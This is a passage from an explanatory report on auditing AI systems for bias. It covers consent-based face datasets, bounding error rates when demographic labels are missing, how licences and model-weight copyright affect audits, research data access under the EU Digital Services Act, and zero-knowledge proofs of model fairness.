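Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. In 2020 two Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM under this law, and then sued companies that had obtained the dataset, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A federal judge in Chicago let the main claims against IBM proceed. In 2022 a judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because too little of what they had done with the dataset took place in Illinois, without finding that the people in the photographs had consented.

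Sony paid people to submit photographs for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) and obtained their informed consent for this use. Xiang and colleagues described the benchmark in *Nature* in November 2025.

| | Diversity in Faces | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Almost a million | 10,318 |
| People | IBM did not identify them | 1,981, from 81 countries and areas |
| Source | Flickr | Paid participants |
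| Consent of the people shown | IBM did not seek it | Informed consent to collection and release |
| Demographic labels | Estimated from the photograph | Age, pronouns and ancestry, as reported by the participants |
| Withdrawal | By sending IBM a link to the photograph | At any time, without losing payment |
| Permitted use | Research | Testing for bias and reducing it, but not general training |

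Tests using FHIBE found that several models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The team traced part of this to the greater variety of their hairstyles, and developers can use this result to decide which photographs to collect next. When the researchers asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, why the person in a photograph had been convicted of a crime, its answers were toxic more often for people with darker skin or with African or Asian ancestry.

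Requiring consent has drawbacks. FHIBE has about one photograph for every hundred in IBM's dataset, and an average of only 24 people per country or area, too few to measure most countries separately. Its participants are willing to share their faces with a technology company, and may differ from people who are not. Withdrawals will also change the test set over time, and Sony has to rely on users to delete the copies they have downloaded. Still, a test set does not need a million faces, and self-reported labels are an advantage because an auditor who guesses ancestry from a photograph builds their own stereotypes into the measurement. Makers of several other face datasets have since withdrawn them, which also leaves auditors unable to use them for testing.

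### What an audit can conclude without labels

Most real datasets have neither complete labels nor none. Auditors often drop the people who left the question blank, which assumes that they resemble those who answered. A safer method is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose, in another invented example, that there are only two groups:

| | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
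| Minority | 60 | 15, or 25% |
| Majority | 900 | 110, or 12% |
| Ethnicity unknown | 40 | 6 |

In the case most favourable to the system, the 34 unflagged unknowns all belong to the minority and the 6 flagged ones to the majority, which gives rates of 16% for the minority and 13% for the majority. In the least favourable case, the rates are 32% and 12%. The auditor can conclude that the minority's rate in this dataset was between 3 and 20 points higher. If 400 people had left the question blank and the model had flagged 60 of them, the minority's rate could be anywhere from 4% to 63%, and the auditor could not tell which group had the higher rate.

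Auditors can narrow the range by estimating the missing labels. US regulators have estimated borrowers' ethnicity from their surnames and neighbourhoods, because lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. These estimates are wrong more often for some people than others. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) showed that they can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is, partly because where people live also affects the outcome being measured. An auditor can check the method on a smaller group who agree to state their ethnicity. Paired tests, which change only the name on an application, need no labels for real people, but they cannot measure how often a system wrongly flags each group in practice.

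Missing labels may matter less when a developer is choosing a method to make a model fairer. Tomar tested this on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, such as predicting income or employment. An automated audit compared ordinary training with four fairness methods and recommended one of them. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label in place, on a new random sample, changed it in 53.8%. The recommendation was therefore unstable even with complete labels, and the first figure alone would overstate the effect of missing ones.

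This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tomar hid the labels from the methods but used them to measure the results, which a real auditor with gaps in the data could not do. Also, with no labels at all, several of the methods became ordinary training, so the audit had few distinct methods left to choose between.

The study also shows that an audit reporting race and sex separately can miss harm to subgroups defined by both. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed the gap on race or sex, it made things worse for some combination of the two, such as women of one race. Some of that is noise, since two ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point and sample produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Most of the excess over that rate came from a method that sets a separate cutoff for each group. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population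 and the worst-off subgroup, so it made the groups more equal largely by serving everyone worse. An auditor with only one of the two labels could report the smaller gap as an improvement without being able to see which subgroup had become worse off.

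## Choosing a licence that permits scrutiny

Auditors can do little with a file posted without a licence, because copyright still restricts copying it. A licence gives permission in advance to everyone who follows its conditions. But even if a publisher has the rights to release everything, the licence it chooses can forbid the checks that the release was meant to allow.

### What a publisher can license

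A licence can only grant rights that the publisher holds, such as copyright in its own code and annotations, or the database right in the EU and the UK. In the US, copyright can also cover a creative selection of items in a dataset.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons why US copyright probably does not cover model weights. First, copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of values in the model. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

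Courts extend copyright to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are different because, unlike object code, they are not a translation of something a programmer wrote. A developer could instead rely on its copyright in the program that runs the weights, but such programs are simple and users can switch to another. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights.

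Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* finds similar obstacles in EU copyright law but suggests that the database right could apply. That right protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new material, but training appears to create the weights. The article argues that training reorganises information already present in the data. This argument seems weak, since nobody could look up a given weight in the training data. Even if a court accepted it, only makers based in the EU hold the right, so it would help a French developer but not an American or Chinese one.

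### When a licence is only a contract

If neither copyright nor a database right covers a model's weights, the licence can still bind as a contract, but only those who agreed to it. Suppose a university makes users click to accept a ban on commercial use before they download its model. A researcher accepts, downloads the weights and gives a copy to a newspaper that never saw the terms. The researcher may have breached the contract, but the newspaper is not a party to it. If copyright covered the weights, the university could sue the newspaper too. The law firm Schoenherr says that in Austria, the limits in a model licence may likewise bind only users who have a contract with the provider. Even people who download a model directly from the provider may not have one. US courts usually enforce terms that people click to accept, but the federal appeals court for the western states does not enforce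 terms that are merely posted on a website.

In the United States, federal copyright law can also override state contract law. Congress left some material free for everyone to copy, and a company that restricts copying of it through terms of use may be undoing that choice. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected X's claims against Bright Data, which had scraped and sold public posts, partly because X did not own the posts and was trying to set up a private copyright system. Other courts are much more willing to enforce such contracts.

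Henderson and Lemley apply these rules to the terms that model developers commonly use. They expect courts to be least likely to enforce bans on building competing models. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced, because they concern something other than copying. Many courts may also enforce a non-commercial clause, since it resembles a requirement that businesses pay. These are predictions, as Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms when they wrote. Meta did send takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

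While the law is this uncertain, a university's lawyers are unlikely to agree that an auditor can ignore a licence on model weights. Henderson and Lemley say one reason to make such terms unenforceable is that they discourage good-faith research. A publisher who wants outside checks should therefore expressly permit them. Licence terms meant to prevent misuse may deter careful people and stop few others.

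### What auditors, journalists and firms may do

Copyright gives a model's owner no control over whether others publish its error rate, because doing so does not copy the model. The standard licences do not restrict this either. They differ mainly in who may use the files, for what purpose, and whether users may share a modified version.

| Licence | Run, modify and compare | Publish a modified version | Newspapers and firms |
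|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 (permissive software licences) | Yes | Yes, with the licence text and notices | Same rights |
| GPL (copyleft software licence) | Yes | Yes, under the GPL and with source code | Same rights |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes, with credit | Same rights |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes, with credit and under the same licence | Same rights |
| CC BY-NC-SA | For non-commercial purposes | As CC BY-SA, for non-commercial purposes | Newspapers uncertain, firms usually excluded |
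| CC BY-ND | Yes | No | Same rights |
| Research-only | If the test counts as permitted research | Often not | Newspapers doubtful, firms usually excluded |
| Behavioural-use (RAIL) | Yes, outside the forbidden uses | Yes, if the same limits go with it | Same rights |
| Companies' own licences | Usually | Usually, with conditions | Depends on the company's exclusions |

Permissive licences suit auditors best and are also the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found them on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined. The GPL also permits every kind of test, but a company may hesitate to build on GPL code because it would have to release its modified version on the same terms.

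Creative Commons wrote its licences for content such as text and photographs, and advises against using them for software. In the licence names, BY requires users to give credit, SA (share-alike) requires adaptations to keep the same licence, NC forbids commercial use, and ND forbids sharing adaptations. An ND licence therefore lets an auditor swap the names in a test question but not publish the altered question, which makes the test hard to repeat.

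The non-commercial (NC) condition is hard to apply to journalism and paid audits. It rules out uses primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A newspaper investigates in the public interest but also sells subscriptions, and an auditing firm may charge a tenants' association for testing a landlord's software. Either use could reasonably be considered commercial or non-commercial. The publisher can remove the doubt by expressly permitting audits and journalism. Users whose copying already falls under fair use or one of the EU's exceptions do not need the licence, and the Creative Commons licences include a term confirming this.

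Research-only licences can also restrict the field of research. Meta's *Aria Synthetic Environments Dataset License Agreement* (2023) permits only non-commercial research in listed fields, such as action recognition and scene understanding. A university could probably test whether a scene-understanding model works equally well in rich and poor homes, but it would first have to decide whether the test counts as research in scene understanding. A newspaper would also have to show that its investigation is research.

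### Behavioural-use licences

Some developers want to share a model widely without letting people use it for surveillance or fake news. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposes writing the forbidden uses into the licence. It argues that companies can ignore ethical guidelines without consequence and that legislation is slow. A licence would let the owner sue for breach of contract and for infringement of intellectual property. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. BigScience, an international research project, used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022.

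BLOOM's licence forbids several uses, including discrimination on legally protected grounds, giving medical advice, and predicting for law enforcement whether someone will commit a crime. An auditor testing for bias might ask BLOOM to rate the risk of reoffending for a thousand invented defendants, changing only their names. The natural reading is that the licence allows this test, because nobody faces a decision based on the answers. But the auditor is still asking for the predictions that the licence is meant to prevent, and a cautious employer may tell her not to. A sentence in the licence exempting tests for bias would solve the problem.

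Only the owner can normally enforce such a licence, so a job applicant whom an employer rejects with the model's help cannot sue under the licence's ban on discrimination, though discrimination law may give her a claim. The owner may not know about the breach or may be unable to afford a lawsuit. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, the owner also lacks one of the two grounds that Contractor and colleagues counted on. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* cites the difficulty of enforcing licences against later users as one reason its expert group moved the duty to do no harm from the licensing requirement to other criteria.

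### Companies' own licences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes both DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 as open-weight, but their licences give auditors different rights. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, with an acceptable use policy. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence, which affects few auditors. Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, and this affects more auditors. A freelance researcher in Berlin, for example, has no licence to run these models' weights, although she may use a product that someone else has built with them.

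The Llama licence also ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A newspaper that sues over the use of its articles would lose permission to test the model for bias.

Licence limits on using a model's outputs can restrict what others do with an audit. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's answers to improve other language models, a ban that Meta dropped with Llama 3.1. Under the older terms, an auditor could publish biased answers as evidence, but a rival developer that had accepted the licence could not use them to train its own model to avoid the same bias. Terms differ between companies and versions, so an auditor has to read the licence that came with the exact model under test.

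### Bans on benchmarking and limits on training

Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's consent. This is often called a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, who published tests in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded with a ban on publishing benchmarks. A similar clause in a model licence would let an auditor measure a bias but let the developer block publication of the results.

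A licence term that forbids users to publish reviews or test results rests on contract alone, and American law limits it. In 2003 a New York court barred the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using a clause that forbade publishing reviews or benchmark results without its approval. Since 2016 a federal statute has voided terms in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. A university or newspaper that accepted the terms as an organisation may not be able to rely on the statute. A publisher who adapts an ordinary software contract for a model should delete any such clause.

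Prohibiting training on a dataset can help auditors, since it discourages developers from training their models on the test data. In 2023 Meta released FACET, a set of images for measuring bias in computer vision, for evaluation only. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Meta's researchers as saying that it "cannot be used for training".

Meta's Casual Conversations data have a narrower limit. The first version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid adults in the US, with labels for self-reported age and gender and for apparent skin tone, as judged by trained annotators. According to the licence summary in Twine's *Casual Conversations Dataset*, users may evaluate models on the labels but may not train models with them. Meta's *Casual Conversations Dataset* lists both testing and training as uses of the data, so the ban seems to cover training with the labels but not all training with the videos. *Casual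 Conversations Dataset Version 2.0* (2023) extends the intended tests to traits such as disability, language and location.

The restriction prevents anyone from using the labels to build a program that guesses a stranger's age, gender or skin tone, which the participants might well object to. An auditor can still calculate error rates for each group, but a developer who finds a gap cannot use the same labels to train the model to close it. Sony's face benchmark, described in the previous section, may be used to reduce bias as well as measure it. However, a model's score on photographs that were used to repair it is weaker evidence that the repair works for other people.

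### A test set with four kinds of source

Suppose a team wants to test whether AI models describe people differently depending on their sex and ethnicity. It has collected 4,000 items: 1,500 photographs under CC BY, 1,000 biographies under CC BY-SA, 800 teaching texts under CC BY-NC-SA, and 700 captioned pictures scraped from websites that state no licence. It has written its own labels and code, and made a second version of each text with a different name in it.

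Licence conflicts arise when the team mixes sources. If it joins a sentence from a biography to one from a teaching text, the result is an adaptation of both. CC BY-SA requires the team to publish the new passage on terms that allow commercial use, but CC BY-NC-SA requires terms that forbid it, so no licence can satisfy both. The team can avoid the conflict by publishing the two texts separately with a script that joins them on the user's computer, because share-alike conditions apply only when someone shares an adaptation. The team can also combine a CC BY photograph with either kind of text, as long as the result carries the text's licence.

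Putting unaltered works side by side does not usually create an adaptation, so one website can hold files under different licences. European teams need to take more care. Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, a new database counts as an adaptation if its maker holds a database right in it and it includes a substantial part of another protected database. A single merged table might then have to carry two incompatible licences, even if the team changed none of the texts. The safest release therefore keeps each source in its own file:

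| Folder | What the team publishes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | All 1,500, with credits and a note of any changes | CC BY |
| Biographies | All 1,000, in both versions | CC BY-SA |
| Teaching texts | All 800, in both versions | CC BY-NC-SA |
| Scraped items | 700 links and file fingerprints, without the pictures or captions | None for the works themselves |
| The team's labels and each model's scores | Everything | CC BY |
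| The team's code | Everything | Apache 2.0 |

The team also has to clear the privacy rights of the people shown or described.

A university can use all 3,300 published works, but a firm can safely use only the 2,500 photographs and biographies. The team should therefore report a separate result for each folder. Suppose a model treats the two versions of a text differently in 120 of the 1,000 biographies and 16 of the 800 teaching texts. If the team publishes only the combined rate of 7.6% (136 out of 1,800), a firm that reruns the test on the biographies alone will get 12% and may conclude that the published figure is wrong.

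Several benchmarks follow parts of this plan. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) builds a fairness test for language models from sources under CC BY, CC BY-SA and the MIT licence, and keeps each source under its original terms. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of image-based web research, goes further by recording the source, owner, licence and required credit for every picture. Its policy is to release only the link and the test's own information when the rights to a picture are unclear. It advises users to recheck each licence before they redistribute a picture, because the record shows only the terms that applied on the day of collection.

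*Flickr Africa* (2023), a study of how image datasets represent Africa, likewise published links, because most of the photographs it analysed were under "All Rights Reserved". The paper adds that links let photographers remove a picture or change its permissions later. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) publishes only its questions and scripts, so users must get the pictures from the original datasets. This respects the original terms, but the test stops working if one of those datasets disappears.

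*FairLex* (2022), a fairness test for programs that analyse legal texts, released its compilation of four sources under a single licence, CC BY-NC-SA, to discourage commercial misuse. The sources all had share-alike licences, and some also banned commercial use. A single licence is easier for users to follow, but it cannot add a ban on commercial use to an adapted CC BY-SA text. It also leaves newspapers and auditing firms unsure about material they might otherwise have used freely.

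### Whether licence labels are correct

The plan above works only if the team knows the licence of each source. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, checked the licences of 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models, meaning to train them further after their main training (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The datasets came from 44 widely used collections. Annotators gathered every licence mentioned for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data and not just to the code. Where they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

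| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no licence stated | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label more permissive than the team's finding | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The team searched for the licences itself and found none for 31% of the datasets. Many of the datasets listed without a licence on the websites therefore did have one. Wrong labels often arose because people had applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

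The count of labels that are too permissive needs care because it includes restricted datasets for which a website gave no licence, which is less misleading than a false permission. The published counts allow a stricter comparison. The team found 432 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face labelled 122 of them (28%) as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. A company that trusted those 122 labels and used the datasets commercially would have broken the creators' terms.

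Some of these classifications are also disputable. The team treated any dataset containing text from OpenAI's models as non-commercial, because OpenAI's terms forbid using that text to build competing models. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that those terms may not bind someone who never agreed to them.

Licence restrictions also vary by language. More than 35% of the datasets in the Turkic, Sino-Tibetan and Japonic language families were restricted to non-commercial use, while 78% of those for programming languages allowed commercial use. A firm that wants to check whether its product works as well in Turkish as in English may therefore have less data it can lawfully use.

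The group later extended its audit to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,916 datasets and also checked the terms of the websites and AI models from which the material came. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the material, measured by amount of text, had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. The figures for source restrictions were 78% for speech and 99% for video, much of which came from YouTube. A dataset's own licence is therefore a poor guide to the restrictions on its sources, although using the data may still be lawful, since a website's terms may not bind later users and an exception may apply.

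Even a correct label may not be enough, because permissive licences require anyone who passes on a file to include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked for both in datasets and models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, and found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. The paper warns that reuse may then fall outside the licence. An owner who chose the label would probably struggle to persuade a court that it meant nothing, but a careful auditor should not have to depend on that. The publisher can fix the problem in a minute by adding a file with the licence text and copyright notice.

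Licence conditions also tend to disappear as people reuse material. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it to an application on GitHub. Where every item had a known licence, a permissive licence on the dataset reached the application in 95.1% of cases, and a share-alike licence in 4.7%. Licences written for AI, including RAIL, passed from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence category, leaving later users with no record of the uses that licence forbids.

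The study calls this "license laundering", which implies that the conditions should have carried over. For share-alike data, that is uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether a model is an adaptation of its training data. *Share Alike and ML* discusses writing a new licence that would expressly require developers to share the trained model on the same terms. The license-laundering study covers only popular models that declare their training data, and just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare theirs. Still, a publisher who chooses a restrictive licence to protect the people in a dataset should expect that most later users will never see the restriction.

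### What counts as open-source AI

A licence label such as Apache 2.0 covers the files a developer chose to release, and has no bearing on those it held back. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has approved software licences since the 1990s, tried to deal with this in October 2024 with a definition of open-source AI. Version 1.0 is still current. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer releases three things:

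- the weights
- the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the system
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The developer must state where the data came from, how it selected and processed them, and where others can get any parts that are public or for sale, but it does not have to release the data. Behavioural-use licences fail the definition because they forbid some purposes, however good the reasons, and Llama's licence fails for the same reason.

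The exemption for data caused the main dispute. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open different models are, sets out the argument that training data are as crucial to a model as its code, because the model could do nothing without them. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to change their software, holds that a machine learning system is free only if its training data are also free. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records, but would not call the resulting system free.

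OSI's supporters answer that a stricter rule would exclude too much. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a developer may be allowed to train on copyrighted works but not to republish them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, defends the definition, arguing that sharing full datasets can be difficult in practice, but it is also working to make open datasets more common. A stricter rule might also push developers who want the label towards old books and other free material, which have the biases that Levendowski described.

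For fairness audits, the critics' argument is stronger. An auditor may learn from a description that a dataset contains few speakers of a dialect, but needs the data itself to search for slurs or trace a biased answer to the examples behind it. A "substantially equivalent" system is not a reliable substitute either. Models trained on the same COMPAS records had very different error rates by group, so a rebuilt model may lack the original's bias or have a new one. A model can therefore qualify for OSI's label even if auditors cannot answer important questions about its fairness, though this does not mean that hospitals should publish their records.

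Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Mozilla prints the ten points of OSI's older software definition beside this result, but the data requirement comes from OSI's 2024 definition for AI. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not make them open-source AI. It adds that users may be unable to audit a model fully without the data or code.

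TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the digital ministers of the G7 countries have published a framework that rejects a simple division of models into open and closed. For an auditor, a list of the released files and their terms is more useful than either label.

Mozilla's count covers only notable releases. Its report describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. Ai2 also publishes the training data for its OLMo models. An auditor studying how training data produce bias can start with these models, although most people use others.

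## Giving access without publishing the files

Few developers can release as much as Ai2 or the Swiss consortium. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records cannot post those records, and its software supplier may refuse to post the code. Both can still give some outsiders access. The table lists ways to do this, from most to least open.

| Form of access | Who can check what | Who chooses the checkers | Legal obstacle it reduces |
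|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Approved users get their own copy and can run any test | Usually the owner or the archive that hosts the files | A contract binds every recipient, so a trade secret can survive |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers can analyse records, code and weights, but take out only results that staff have checked | Often a committee or regulator | Nobody receives a copy, which lowers the privacy risk and avoids republishing copyrighted works |
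| Research interface | Registered researchers can send inputs and read outputs | The owner | Code, weights and training data stay with the owner |
| Appointed auditor | One person or firm sees whatever the contract or law allows, and everyone else sees a report | The owner, unless a law gives the choice to a regulator | A duty of confidence protects trade secrets |

If the files contain personal data, each of these four arrangements still needs a lawful basis. If they include ethnicity labels collected under Article 4a of the AI Act, the Act's limits on sharing those labels may rule out all four.

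### How the four arrangements work in practice

MIMIC-IV-ED, a set of records from about 425,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, is a gated download. The hosts removed names and shifted dates, and anyone who completes a course in research ethics and signs an agreement can download a copy. Two teams that disagree can therefore run each other's code on the same records. But a host cannot see what users do with their copies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating on public websites.

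A secure research environment keeps the files on the host's computers. OpenSAFELY, which covers family doctors' records for most people in England, is among the strictest. Researchers write their code using made-up records, the platform runs it on the real ones, and staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a patient. The platform also publishes the code and a log of every run.

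Researchers still depend on the host to load the right data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had provided to academics left out about half of its American users, those with no clear political leaning. An Italian researcher noticed the omission only because the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Owners should therefore publish some totals that researchers can compare with the data they are given access to.

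Through a research interface, the owner can give approved researchers more than customers get, such as the model's probability for each answer. Queries alone can still miss discrimination, as Casper and colleagues argued. The owner can also raise the price or close the service. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives examples from social media: X charges high fees for its interface, Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool, and TikTok's research interface is buggy and incomplete.

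An appointed auditor may see more than anyone else, but the public has to trust the auditor's findings, as it did after the confidential inspection of DWP's benefits model. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an outside audit every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the platforms' risk assessments and audits as legalistic, long and often hard to understand.

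### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks". The data's owner does not choose the researchers. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to the right to non-discrimination among the systemic risks. A team could, for example, request data on who saw a social network's adverts for well-paid jobs, to check whether the network showed them less often to women.

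The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the digital regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect them, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days. For most large platforms that is the Irish regulator.
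3. If it agrees, it sends the platform a request that sets the dates and form of access. It can insist on a secure environment with individual log-ins, access records and enough computing power for the research.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
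5. The regulator decides on the changes. A platform that disagrees can propose mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline, or go to court.

A trade secret therefore affects how researchers get the data more than whether they get them. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal but may justify stricter security. The regulator must consider how well the platform has supported its claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. The regulation also gives platforms the special ground they need under Article 9 of the GDPR to share data about traits such as religion or health, but researchers need their own ground.

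The procedure opened in October 2025 and had produced very little access a year later. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator refused the application, finding that it failed five of seven conditions. One of the five was proof that the three applicants were eligible researchers. All of them worked at Dutch universities, but they had sent documents in a language that the regulator does not officially use. The team now advises applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

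Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that regulators had not yet approved any, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. An auditor who needs an answer within a year cannot count on Article 40, although a new procedure is bound to start slowly and strict checks are reasonable for data that may reveal what people read and whom they know.

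A separate part of the article covers public data, such as posts that anyone can see, and is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. The Commission has enforced this part more firmly, fining X in December 2025 partly for obstructing this kind of research. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out.

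Article 40 may soon help researchers study a chatbot. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties. Researchers will then be able to ask OpenAI for internal data, such as the results of tests it ran before changing a feature. Article 40 does not cover models used by banks, hospitals or benefits offices.

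### Proving fairness without showing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check a claim about a model without letting anyone see it. Kroll and colleagues' tools can prove that an agency applied one fixed rule to everyone, and newer systems can also prove how fair the rule is by a stated measure. Suppose a bank wants to keep its loan model secret:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
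2. The bank and an auditor agree on a measure, a limit and some test data. They might agree that approval rates for men and women should differ by no more than 5 percentage points across 10,000 applications. The auditor should reveal the applications only after the bank has committed.
3. The bank runs the model on the applications and calculates the gap.
4. The bank's software breaks the whole calculation into simple arithmetic steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that weights matching the commitment meet the limit.
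5. The auditor's software checks the proof. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that they meet the limit.
6. When a customer applies for a loan, the bank proves that the same committed weights produced the decision.

The main difficulty is that proving a calculation was done correctly can take orders of magnitude longer than doing it. The systems below reduce this work in different ways, and they prove different things.

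Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each applicant a personal certificate. For a model *f* and an applicant *x\**, the certificate is a distance ε such that:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x\**) for every *x* whose non-sensitive details are within ε of those of *x\**

The sensitive attributes of *x* can take any value. If ε is large, the applicant would have got the same decision with a different sex or ethnicity, even if their income or savings had also been somewhat different. This kind of neural network divides all possible applicants into regions and applies a linear formula within each. To find ε, the program starts in the applicant's region and works outwards until it reaches the nearest point where the decision changes. It repeats this for every value of the sensitive attribute and reports a cautious estimate of the shortest distance.

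The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, and *Certified but Private* (2026) points out that proving time does too. The largest network Yadav and colleagues tested had two hidden layers, one with eight neurons and one with two. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) compares groups instead of certifying individuals. The bank answers customers almost as quickly as usual and records each decision so that any change to the record can be detected. An auditor later picks a random sample of decisions, and the bank produces the slow proofs only for those. The sample barely needs to grow with the number of customers. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample size as 7,600 decisions out of a million.

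Zhang and colleagues' own system needs no individual records. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and population statistics, such as each group's average income. For example, if a model's score is 0.2 times income plus 0.1 times years in a job, both on a standard scale, and the groups' averages differ by 0.5 on income and by 1 on years, their average scores must differ by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, whoever the individuals are. For a neural network, the system calculates how much each layer could enlarge such a difference, which gives only an upper limit. The limit applies only to the gap in average output, so a bank that approves everyone above a cutoff could have a wider gap in approvals.

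| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One person's decision would not change with their sensitive attributes | Two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 neurons | About 1.2 minutes per person on the German data |
| OATH | The gap in approval rates among real customers is within a limit | 42.5 million weights | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus 9.7 seconds per audited decision |
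| FairZK | The gap in average output cannot exceed a stated figure | 47 million weights | 343 seconds in total |

The published times are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a model with only 62,000 weights. That is 45 seconds per audited decision, far longer than Franzese and colleagues report for a model almost 700 times as large. A bank should time any system on its own model before promising proofs to a regulator.

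Proofs are already practical for some ordinary lending data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved the gap in approval rates on 32,768 real US mortgage applications, split into 32 batches that took under four seconds each. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. Proofs for large language models take much longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 7,600 proofs would take 79 days, though faster methods or more machines would shorten this.

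### What a proof leaves open

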